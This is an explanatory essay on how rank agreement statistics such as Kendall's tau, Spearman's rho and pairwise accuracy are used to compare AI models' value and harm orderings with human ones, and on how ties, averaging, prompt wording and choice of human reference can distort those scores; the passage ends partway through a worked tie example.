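# What rank agreement metrics hide when evaluating value-aligned models

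## How is a model's ordering compared with a human one?

Value alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose judgments and actions fit what people want and think right. A common way to measure progress on it is to compare a model's ordering of items with a human one. People and the model each order the same items, say from most to least harmful, and the researcher computes one number for how closely the model's order matches the human order, called the reference ordering. This closeness is called rank agreement, whichever formula is used to compute it. The three main formulas are Kendall's tau, Spearman's rho and pairwise accuracy.

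Researchers like orderings because raw scores are hard to compare. One rater's 7 may be another's 4, and a model's score may have no natural unit. Ranks avoid this problem because they use only the order of the items.

### What people and models put in order

Some studies order actions by how wrong they are. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and collected human ratings of each one for morality and for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. Sorting the actions by average rating gives a reference ordering.

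Other studies rank the values themselves by priority. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) gave language models a list of twelve values for responsible AI, including privacy, safety, fairness and performance, and told each model to pick the five most important. They ran the prompt 50 times per model and ranked the values by how often the model picked them. They then compared these rankings with published survey results from a representative sample of the US population and from AI practitioners. Across the eight models they examined most closely, Spearman's rho ranged from 0.694 to 0.882 against the practitioners and from 0.371 to 0.533 against the US sample, where none of the correlations was statistically significant. For one model, phi-4, rho was 0.408 against the US sample and 0.882 against the practitioners, so a rank agreement score means little unless the reader knows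 whose ordering was the reference.

A third body of work ranks answers to a prompt by how much people prefer them, and two kinds of model do much of the ranking.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how good people would find the answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected", where the labels come from people or from automated checks. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for such models, give the standard rule that links scores to preferences, the Bradley–Terry model:

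P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 12 and 11, because the probability depends only on the difference between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends that developers check a reward model by its accuracy on pairs held back from training, its calibration and its effects in use, and not treat the raw score as an absolute measure of worth. Developers use reward models to train chatbots to produce high-scoring answers, to filter training data, or to select one answer from several.

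A judge model is a language model that grades or ranks the outputs of other models, usually under written instructions. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, explains that researchers use judge models because they are cheaper and faster than human graders. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguish three formats, in which the judge scores one answer at a time, chooses between two, or ranks a longer list. All three can produce preferences between pairs of answers, because a researcher can infer these from scores or ranks. Researchers can then compare the judge's preferences with those of experts. On a set of long documents that experts had already assessed, the best combination of model and instructions that Chen and colleagues tried reached an average accuracy of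 67%.

Much of this literature uses "aligned" in a narrow sense. Yamani and colleagues explicitly use the word for the statistical correlation between models' rankings or selections and those of human groups. Wynn and colleagues have a broader goal, that a model with few explicit restrictions should still learn solutions people find acceptable. A high correlation on a list of items is at best evidence that a model meets this broader goal. In the study by Yamani and colleagues, the models' priorities among concrete software requirements were often inconsistent with the values the same models had put first in the abstract.

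### Where the human ordering comes from

A reference ordering depends on the procedure that produced it. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) lists ratings and rankings as the two most common forms of human feedback in psychometrics, the field that measures psychological data.

With ratings, people score each item separately. In the survey behind *Value Entanglement* (2026), a study of how language models represent different kinds of "good", people rated each action on a slider from −10 (very morally wrong) to +10 (very morally virtuous). To get an ordering, a researcher averages each item's ratings and sorts the items by their means. But averaging can hide disagreement between raters. If every rater gives one action a 0, while half the raters give another action −10 and half give it +10, both actions have a mean of 0 and get the same place in the reference ordering.

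In a forced ranking, people must order the items even when they see little difference between them. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, had 17 pairs of students compare the outputs of three small language models on about a thousand prompts chosen to provoke harmful replies. The students marked harmless outputs 0 and ranked the harmful ones from 1 (least) to 3 (most). Their instructions stated that "ties are not allowed", even for two outputs of nearly equal harm. Part of the order in such a reference ranking therefore comes from the ban on ties rather than from real differences.

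Pairwise comparison requires less of the rater, who sees two items and picks the better or the worse. Each choice gives only relative information, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* points out, and its usefulness depends heavily on which items the researcher pairs. The choices form an ordering only if they are transitive, meaning that someone who judges X worse than Y and Y worse than Z must also judge X worse than Z. If the choices form a cycle instead, no ranked list can represent them, so there is no human ordering to compare with the model's using tau or rho.

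Earlier experiments have found that human moral judgments are transitive under suitable statistical models. Transitivity holds less reliably for language models. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of short stories, each violating a different moral principle such as loyalty or sanctity, and told the models to choose the morally worse one. They did this for six bands of severity and with the two stories in either order, which makes 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. In 36 of the 60 sets, one fixed ordering of the principles fitted the choices, in the weak sense that the model gave at least even odds to the choice that the ordering implied. Only 8 sets met a stricter threshold of 90%. Reversing which story came first changed the resulting ranking, or the way transitivity failed, in 26 of 30 cases.

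Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, as evaluators commonly do. Four of the five models then had clear orderings that were similar to one another and close to the typical human ordering at both ends. For three of those four, the averaged ordering didn't match the ordering from any individual set. The researchers ran the models without step-by-step reasoning and read each choice off the probabilities for the first word or word fragment of the reply, and a model that reasons first might be more consistent. Still, a rank agreement coefficient computed on averaged choices can reflect an ordering that the model never followed in any one set.

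Presentation also affects models' judgments on questions that aren't moral. When Chen and colleagues swapped the positions of two pieces of creative writing, GPT-4o-mini contradicted its earlier preference on 78.7% of pairs, and Kimi-K2.6 on 10.6%. They address this by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results, which is sensible but leaves the inconsistency out of the final score.

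### Counting pairs: Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy

If neither ordering contains ties (items that share a rank), a pair of items is concordant when the model and the reference ordering place the two in the same order, and discordant when they place them in opposite orders. A list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a list of ten has 45.

Write C for the number of concordant pairs, D for the number of discordant ones, and N for the number of all pairs. Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall developed in 1938, is

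tau = (C − D) / N

Kendall's τ equals 1 when the two orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Two unrelated orderings give 0 on average. D, the number of pairs that the two lists order differently, is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items that turns the model's list into the reference.

Pairwise accuracy is simpler still:

accuracy = C / N

Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a model orders the same way people do, runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. In work on reward models, it is usually called ranking accuracy, and each pair is normally a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, measures the share of such comparisons in which the model scores the chosen answer higher.

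Without ties, tau and accuracy are the same measurement in different units. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, set out the derivation for a quite different purpose. They wanted to know whether small language models rank training datasets in the same order as large ones do, but the algebra does not depend on what the items are. Every pair is either concordant or discordant, so C + D = N, and D = N − C. Substituting this into the formula for tau gives

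tau = (C − (N − C)) / N = (2C − N) / N = 2 × (C / N) − 1

and therefore

tau = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 80% is equivalent to a tau of 0.6, and an accuracy of 90% to a tau of 0.8. A reader who sees "80% of pairs correct" in one paper and "tau = 0.6" in another may well think the first result is much stronger, although they are equal. Heineman and colleagues prefer accuracy because it is easier to interpret. An accuracy of 80% means that four in five pairs agree. This conversion fails when there are ties, but tie-corrected versions of tau exist.

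The conversion also needs care with reward model benchmarks that give just two answers per prompt. Each prompt is then a list of two items, with a tau of 1 if the model orders the pair correctly and −1 if it doesn't, and 2 × accuracy − 1 is the average of these taus. This average doesn't measure how the model would order answers to different prompts, or a larger set of answers to the same prompt.

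### Measuring distances in rank: Spearman's rho

Spearman's rho, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904, starts from each item's position instead of from pairs. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, computed on ranks in place of scores. When there are no ties it reduces to a short formula. Let d be the difference between an item's rank in the reference ordering and its rank in the model's. Then

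rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rho, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1. Its formula squares the difference between each item's two ranks, so one item that moves four places adds 16 to the sum, while four items that each move one place add 4 in total. Heineman and colleagues therefore describe rho as more sensitive than tau to large differences in rank.

Suppose a model orders ten items as a human did, except that it swaps the first with the second, the third with the fourth, the fifth with the sixth and the seventh with the eighth. Four of the 45 pairs are then discordant, so tau is (41 − 4)/45 = 0.822. Eight items have each moved one place, so the squared rank differences sum to 8, and rho is 1 − 48/990 = 0.952. If the four discordant pairs had come from one item moving four places, tau would still be 0.822, but rho would be lower.

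Both formulas give the same result whether items are ranked from most to least harmful or from least to most, as long as the two orderings run in the same direction.

### Ten actions and two models

Suppose people rank ten actions from most harmful (action 1) to least harmful (action 10). Two models rank the same actions, and each makes one mistake.

Model A moves action 1 down to fifth place, giving the order 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10. Model B moves action 10 up to sixth place, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 6, 7, 8, 9. In both lists the other nine actions are in the right order relative to one another, but each action that the misplaced one passed shifts by one place.

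| Action (its reference rank) | Rank from Model A | d² for A | Rank from Model B | d² for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Sum | | 20 | | 20 |

For Model A the discordant pairs are action 1 with each of actions 2, 3, 4 and 5. For Model B they are action 10 with each of actions 6, 7, 8 and 9. That makes 4 discordant pairs out of 45 for either model, and 41 concordant ones:

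accuracy = 41/45 = 0.911

tau = (41 − 4)/45 = 37/45 = 0.822

The identity gives the same tau: 2 × 0.911 − 1 = 0.822. For rho, the squared differences sum to 20 in both cases:

rho = 1 − (6 × 20)/(10 × 99) = 1 − 120/990 = 0.879

On all three measures, Model A and Model B receive identical scores.

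## When is agreement with a human ordering informative?

Researchers have good reasons to keep only the order of the items, although any single number leaves something out. The resulting score is worth having if it predicts something else, such as how the model behaves or how it judges cases outside the test.

### Why researchers compare orders

Ranks remove differences in how raters use a scale, which is partly why Wynn and colleagues chose Spearman's rho. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Beyond correlation*, a study of how researchers validate automatic graders, that the distance from "neutral" to "agree" may not equal the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree".

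Ranks are also less sensitive to outliers. Suppose people score five actions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50. The extreme score lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.74, while rho is still 1.

Collecting an ordering can take little effort, depending on the method. Comparing every pair of 50 actions takes 1,225 questions, while rating each action takes only 50. Researchers usually ask about a sample of the pairs and use a statistical model to estimate the full order.

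*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether orderings are also steadier. For each of the ten values in Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which include security, benevolence and power, several language models judged how strongly each of 10,000 short texts supports or opposes it. In one condition, the models scored each text from −10 to 10. In the other, they ranked texts against each other, mostly two at a time, and a statistical model converted the results into scores on the same scale. Ranking reduced the average variance in a text's scores from 12.6 to 2.1 and how often scores flipped between positive and negative from 48% to 29%. Pairwise accuracy against human labels rose from 77.4% to 84.2%.

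Part of this gain probably comes from pooling, because each ranking-based score combines several comparisons while each rating is a single answer. The judges were language models, so the experiment doesn't show that people's orderings are equally steady.

### Human-like similarity and safer learning

A measure can give consistent results and still be unrelated to what a model does. Wynn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that link an artificial agent's rank correlation with people to the choices it makes.

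Their 50 action descriptions came from the "Justice" part of ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments. Twenty people rated each action for morality from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good). Another 200 people rated pairs of actions for similarity, until each of the 1,225 pairs had more than 20 ratings. The researchers then obtained similarity scores for the same pairs from 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that the distance between two lists measures how alike the texts are. The other four were GPT models prompted to rate similarity.

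A simple learning agent uses each model's similarity scores as a fixed "map" of the actions. The agent starts with no information about which actions are good. At each of 1,000 steps, it chooses one of ten actions drawn at random from a set of 25. Its reward is the action's average morality rating plus a little noise. The map lets the agent generalise, so after a low reward for stealing a quarter from a storekeeper, it lowers its estimate for actions that the map places nearby. In a second phase, the agent stops learning and chooses among the 25 actions it hasn't yet seen. The researchers ran this 100 times per language model and recorded the mean morality of the chosen actions and the number of "bad" actions, those rated below 50.

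Alignment here means the Spearman correlation between a model's similarity scores and people's. It ranged from 0.063 to 0.396, and GPT-4 scored highest. Across the models, alignment correlated with the two outcomes as follows.

| Phase | Mean morality | Number of bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.36 | +0.139 |
| Unseen actions | 0.631 | −0.691 |

On unseen actions, agents with more human-like maps chose better and did less harm. The link was stronger (0.77 and −0.774) when the researchers computed alignment only on pairs of one seen and one unseen action, because the agent relies on those similarities to generalise. An agent that used people's similarity ratings took about 38 bad actions in 1,000 learning steps, compared with 594 for an agent whose map reflected only the length of each description.

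The +0.139 means that agents with more human-like maps took slightly more bad actions while learning. The same happened when the agents learned compassion, integrity and loyalty instead of morality. Wynn and colleagues found that the better-aligned agents took more actions rated just under 50 but far fewer rated near 0. The count of bad actions hides this difference because an action rated 49 adds as much to it as one rated 2. An agent that takes 40 actions rated 49 therefore looks worse than one that takes 30 actions rated 2.

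The experiment is good evidence that agreement with people can matter for behaviour. But the ordering behind the correlation ranks pairs of actions from least to most alike and contains no moral ranking. A similarity map can place stealing a quarter close to refusing to pay a taxi driver without indicating that either is wrong. The agent learned which actions were wrong from its rewards, and the same map would have helped it learn the reverse if the researchers had inverted the morality ratings. A rho of 0.4 between similarity ratings therefore can't substitute for a rho of 0.4 between two moral rankings.

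Wynn and colleagues also had nine chat models choose actions directly and, separately, rate the actions for morality. Models with more human-like similarity scores tended to give morality ratings closer to people's, but the correlation with the ratings' squared error was only −0.149. Most of these models averaged less than one bad action per run, so there was little misbehaviour for any alignment score to predict.

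### Do models have value rankings to compare?

Other researchers rank a model's values directly. Such a ranking is worth comparing with a human one only if it predicts the model's own choices. A researcher who writes as Tim on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, tested this with 43,960 questions from *Stress Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). Each question sets two of 3,302 values against each other, such as "legal justice" and "experience sharing". An automatic grader scores how far the model's answer expresses each value.

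Tim treated every question as a contest between two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model that gave each value a strength, rather than each answer a score. Tim fitted the model to 90% of the contests, used it to predict the remaining 10%, and repeated this 50 times with different splits. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for o4-mini, where guessing would give 50%. A ranking of o4-mini's values is little help in predicting its choices, so we would learn little from how well that ranking matched a human one.

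For the more predictable models, the rankings carried over to some new settings. Tim used Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool in which an AI agent holds long conversations with the model under test, on 20 pairs of values and four models. The rankings predicted which value the model would favour better than chance, and did best when the two values differed widely in strength. They failed on a question closer to safety, which was whether a model would refuse borderline requests. Tim rewrote such requests to appeal to the values a model ranked highly, and this generally had no effect on refusals. The samples were small, with only ten handwritten requests, but the result fits the idea that refusals follow learned rules that override a model's other priorities.

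*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares models directly with people. It uses a Q-sort, a psychology method in which people sort statements into columns that each hold a fixed number. Thirty-five people sorted 140 moral statements by priority into nine columns, with eight statements in the highest column and eight in the lowest. Twelve models ranked the same statements, ten times at each of two randomness settings, and the researchers divided their rankings into columns of the same sizes as the human ones.

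The human sorts fell into three viewpoints, and the researchers compared each model's average sort with the viewpoint it matched best. Even so, the median correlation was 0.143 and the highest was 0.332. For their main measure, they tested whether statements that lie close together in the human sorts also lie close together in the model's. These Spearman correlations ranged from −0.040 to 0.176.

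The second set of figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The human map of the statements is based on differences between viewpoints, while a model's map is based on differences between its own repeated runs, which may be mostly noise. Two Qwen models produced identical results in every run, so no map could be computed for them. The simpler comparison avoids this problem and also showed little agreement. The study also distinguishes consistency from alignment. Repeated sorts by Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.997 at the less random setting, but its map correlated with the human one at −0.033.

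### Does agreement carry over to new cases?

Studies of moral scenarios often find far higher agreement than this. Dillion and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate 464 scenarios, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a result generalizes. They took 30 of the scenarios and wrote a second version of each, changing few words but much of the meaning. "Cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" became "to shave him", and a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted ones.

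In all, 374 people in the United States rated either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both. One of them, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 trained on about 10 million human responses from psychological experiments. The correlations below are Pearson correlations on average ratings, and the last column gives the average absolute change in rating from the original scenario to the new one.

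| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Rater's own original and reworded ratings | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

Human ratings changed much more than the models' when the meaning changed. The average human rating of the prisoner campaign fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's went from 3.86 to 3.81. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning.

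Correlation fell partly because many of the new scenarios are odd or morally neutral. Their average human ratings are closer to zero, and correlations tend to fall when ratings vary less. That can't explain why GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed. All four models are old, and newer ones may well respond to the changed words. The result still shows that a model's ratings can agree almost perfectly with human ratings on familiar items but poorly on slightly reworded ones.

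A correlation of 0.99 was also easier to achieve on the original scenarios than it sounds. People rated 16 of the scenarios at 2.4 or higher and the other 14 at −1.96 or lower, with nothing in between. A rater that gave every good action +1 and every bad action −1 would also reach a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the human averages. GPT-4o-mini came close to doing this, as all its average ratings were either above 2.9 or below −3.4.

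Counting pairs in the published ratings gives a different picture. The 30 scenarios form 435 pairs, and 224 of these join a good action to a bad one. GPT-4o-mini ordered all 224 as people did. Of the 120 pairs of good actions, it agreed with people on 54 and disagreed on 62. Of the 91 pairs of bad actions, it agreed on 56 and disagreed on 30. (The remaining nine pairs tied in the model's rounded averages.) That makes 334 concordant pairs and 92 discordant ones:

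tau = (334 − 92)/435 = 0.556

The ratings with a Pearson correlation of 0.99 have a tau of only 0.56. Their pairwise accuracy is 77%, while a model that could only tell good actions from bad and guessed the order within each group would average 76%. Some of the disagreement within the groups is due to chance, because people's average ratings for the good actions all lie within one point of each other, but tau at least reflects that disagreement.

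A score on a list like this one therefore depends heavily on how many easy pairs the list contains. The Q-sort had no divide as clear as the one between rescuing kittens and shaking babies, which may be one reason its correlations were so much lower.

### Rankings that change with the prompt

A model can rank the same values differently depending on how the researcher asks. *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of shifting the value rankings of eight models, including direct instructions, persuasion and assigned personas. The rankings of large models shifted much more than those of small ones. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a capable assistant should be able to take on a role when asked. But it means that a ranking describes a model under a particular prompt.

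A model's ranking of values can also shift without anyone trying to change it. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values and then a set of dilemmas in which two of the values conflict. GPT-4o scored the answers on a six-point scale for how strongly they expressed each value. In the dilemmas, tradition and benevolence rose relative to the other values in all ten models, by 0.78 and 0.64 points on average. Conformity fell in nine models, by an average of 0.99 points. Some of these shifts may come from the study's design, which paired each value only with the values that conflict with it in Schwartz's theory.

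*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) avoided that problem by using the same 5,144 situations for all three response formats. Models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote free answers. For the 17 model configurations with complete data, *STONIC* derived an ordering of Schwartz's ten values from each format. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. The figures for free answers are rough because the software that inferred values from text found none in nearly half the answers.

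These correlations limit what a good score in one format can reveal about another. Suppose a model's ratings give an ordering that correlates with the human one at 0.9, and its free answers give an ordering that correlates with its ratings at 0.43. If r₁ and r₂ are these two correlations, the third, between people and the free answers, can lie anywhere in the range

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) = 0.387 ± 0.394

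which runs from about 0 to 0.78. An excellent match on a rating task is thus compatible with no match at all in what the model writes.

Changing the wording of instructions can matter as much as changing the format. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased their instructions, GPT-5.1's average sorts under the two wordings correlated at 0.099 at one randomness setting and 0.302 at the other. GPT-5.1 was inconsistent even under identical wording, with two sorts correlating at only about 0.48. But each average covered three runs, and averages of three such runs should correlate at roughly 0.7 if the wording made no difference.

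*Stick to your Role!* (2024) compared the stability of models' value orderings across conversation topics with that of people's in two studies lasting years, including one that followed people from age 20 to 28. The models' values were less stable when only the topic changed than people's were over the whole period.

Other evidence is more favourable. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.87 between a model's value orderings on two very different sets of prompts. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) found that average value rankings stayed much the same across prompts and largely reproduced international human rankings, although a bare questionnaire often produced self-contradictory individual profiles. These results conflict less with the unfavourable evidence than they seem to, because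 the first concerns an ordering of only five broad dimensions and the second concerns averages over many simulated people. Coarse, averaged orderings are more stable than fine ones from a single prompt, so agreement on a coarse ordering is little evidence of agreement on a fine one.

Research that gives models social surveys has run into the same difficulties. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, to four small models. He measured the average squared difference between a model's answers and a country's, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Mistral reasoned first and he sampled many answers, its difference from the United States was 0.022, within the range of 0.009 to 0.024 between Western countries. When he took only the single answer built from the model's most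 probable next words, the difference rose to 0.188, well above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

Libovický also checked whether models' answers to different questions correlated as people's do. Someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society, for instance, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He correlated the answers to every pair of questions, across respondents for a country and across runs for a model, and measured how far apart the resulting tables were. Human populations differed from each other by 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral, in the same set-up that had closely matched American averages, differed from the American table by 1.62. It gave roughly the right answer to each question, but the correlations between its answers were unlike those in any of the countries.

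### When people disagree with each other

Averaging can also hide disagreement between whole groups of people. In the Q-sort study, 22 people defined the first of the three viewpoints, eight the second and five the third. An average over everyone would mostly reflect the first group, so a model that sorted the statements exactly as the smallest group did could score badly, even though real people hold that view. Wynn and colleagues found a related problem when they had agents learn how difficult each action is. More human-like similarity scores gave no reliable benefit on unseen actions. The researchers suspect this is because difficulty depends on who is acting, so the average doesn't describe any particular person.

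Averaging human responses can also make models that lack human variety look better than they are. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which compares models with respondents to the World Values Survey, reports that advanced models converge on a narrow, idealised core of values. A model near the centre of human opinion can agree well with the average person while failing to represent most people.

If people agree only moderately with each other, a model's score should be compared with a human score. A rho of 0.6 would be poor if one rater typically matched another at 0.9, but very good if raters matched each other at 0.5. Elangovan and colleagues show that even this comparison can mislead. In one of their datasets, five people judged about 10,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers measured agreement with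 Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. People agreed with each other at 0.70. Claude 3 Sonnet's majority answer over 20 runs agreed with the human majority at 0.72, so the model seemed to do as well as a person.

Elangovan and colleagues then split the items by how far the five people had agreed.

| Human labels | Share of items | People with each other | Model majority with human majority |
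|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model seemed to agree with people as well as they agree with each other because of the disputed items. On these, individual people agree poorly by definition, while comparing the model with the human majority smooths out individual differences. On the items where all five people gave the same answer, the model gave a different one 11% of the time. A simulation shows that with enough disputed items, even a random labeller can look as good as a human. When two people give different labels, a random third label agrees with each of them at least as well as they agree with each other, whether it matches one of them or neither.

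The choice of human reference can change which model ranks first. In a second dataset, experts rated summaries of news articles from 1 to 5. On the summaries whose relevance the experts disagreed about most, Mistral Large had the highest Spearman correlation of three automatic graders with the experts' median rating (0.42), but Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest correlation with a single expert's ratings (0.22).

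Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for items people are certain about and items they aren't. For a test of values, the unanimous items matter most, because an error there can't be excused as a reasonable difference of opinion. It is also fairer to score each person against the average of the others, and the model against those same averages.

Even if a model and a human rater had equal scores, their errors could differ in kind. Different people tend to make different mistakes, so a group of raters can correct them. Claude 3 Sonnet's repeated runs on the sentence pairs agreed with each other at 0.96, so when it was wrong, it was usually wrong in the same way every time.

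## What do ties do to the score?

The basic formulas for tau and pairwise accuracy assume that neither ordering has ties. If two items share a score or rank, their pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and the researcher needs a rule for counting it. With few ties, the choice of rule hardly matters. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the 30 moral scenarios left nine of 435 pairs tied, and dropping those nine would raise tau only from 0.556 to 0.568. But in some human data about half of all pairs are tied, and then which of two models looks better can depend on the rule.

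### Where ties come from

People may give two items the same score because they consider them equal. For example, two polite refusals of the same request are equally harmless. People may also be unable to tell which item is worse, as with an insult and a leaked phone number. Or they may see a difference that the scale is too coarse to record. On a scale from 0 to 3, a rater may have to give two threats a 3 even if one seems somewhat worse.

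The recorded scores are the same in each case, but they mean different things for a model that ranks one item above the other. If people hold the items equal, the model is wrong. If people can't tell them apart, there is no human order for the model to contradict. If the scale hid a difference, the model's order may well be right. More data can help separate these cases, since a finer scale reveals hidden differences and asking again shows whether a rater's answer is stable. Indecision also differs from equality in that a rater may be unable to separate X from Y, or Y from Z, and still see clearly that X is worse than Z.

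Value judgments are prone to all of these ties. Many outputs tie at the lowest level of harm because they are harmless. In Atil and colleagues' study of three small models, the students marked 42% of Mistral's outputs as harmless, 39% of MPT's and 51% of StableLM's, although the researchers had chosen prompts to provoke harm. If these labels were independent of each other, about 19% of pairs would be two harmless outputs. The true share is probably higher, because some prompts provoke harm from every model and others from none. The students also had five criteria for harm, including discriminatory language and leaks of personal information, and could apply them however they found relevant. Two outputs that are harmful by different criteria may have no clear order.

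### Rankings without ties

The students' instructions banned ties between harmful outputs, so a near tie looks the same as a large difference. The ban also puts a ceiling on the score of even a very good model. Suppose that a share s of the pairs in a reference ordering are really ties, which the raters broke at random. A model that orders every other pair correctly will match only half of these on average, so its expected scores are

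accuracy = 1 − s/2

tau = 1 − s

If s is 0.3, the model gets an accuracy of 0.85 and a tau of 0.7, and a reader would blame the model for the shortfall. Raters may also break ties by habit, for example by treating the longer output as more harmful, and a model with the same habit then scores higher.

Forced ranks cause another problem when researchers pool them across prompts. Atil and colleagues point out that a 1 marks the least harmful output in the set "1, 2, 3" but the most harmful in "0, 0, 1", and conclude that ordinary rank correlations don't apply to their data. That conclusion seems too strong, because the labels still order the outputs within a prompt, so researchers could compute tau for each prompt separately. But each tau would use only three pairs, and a prompt whose three outputs were all harmless would have no order to match.

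### How four coefficients count a tied pair

*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives the most thorough treatment of ties in this kind of evaluation. It covers machine translation, where researchers test automatic metrics (programs that score translations) by comparing the metrics' scores with human scores. The same mathematics applies to a model that scores actions or answers.

As before, C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. Three more counts cover the ties: T_h for pairs tied only in the human scores, T_m for pairs tied only in the model's, and T_hm for pairs tied in both. The number of all pairs is then

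N = C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm

Kendall's original coefficient, now called tau-a, is (C − D)/N. Every tied pair counts in the denominator but not in the numerator, so when the human scores contain ties, even a model that copies those scores exactly can't reach 1.

Tau-b, which Kendall published in 1945, corrects for this:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m))

The first bracket counts the pairs that the model orders, and the second counts the pairs that people order. Pairs tied in both sets of scores drop out, so an exact copy gets 1. A pair tied in just one set increases the denominator and pulls the coefficient toward 0. If either side gives every item the same score, tau-b is undefined. Researchers usually drop such groups of items from the average, which a model can exploit by tying every item in a group.

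Tau-c, which Alan Stuart proposed in 1953, suits scales of different lengths, such as three grades from people and a hundred from a model. If k is the number of distinct values on the side that has fewer of them, then

tau-c = 2(C − D) / (n²(k − 1)/k)

Tau-c divides C − D by n²(k − 1)/(2k), the number of pairs that would have an order if the n items were spread evenly over k grades. This divisor depends only on n and k, so tied pairs affect tau-c only by reducing C and D.

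Goodman and Kruskal's gamma ignores ties altogether:

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

A model that ties every pair except one, and gets that one right, has a gamma of 1.

### Six items, two models

Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six items. The human scores are h = [0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2], and two metrics give m1 = [0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1] and m2 = [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. If the scores measured harm, four answers would be harmless, one mildly harmful and one more harmful. Metric m1 matches the human scores on the four harmless answers but swaps the two harmful ones. Metric m2 puts the harmful answers in the right order but gives different scores to the harmless ones, which people scored equally.

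Six items form 15 pairs, and the human scores tie six of them. For m1, C = 8, D = 1 and T_hm = 6, so it gets one pair wrong. For m2, C = 9, D = 0 and T_h = 6, so it gets six wrong, if inventing an order counts as an error. Tau-b is

m1: (8 − 1)/√(9 × 9) = 0.78

m2: (9 − 0)/√(15 × 9) = 0.77

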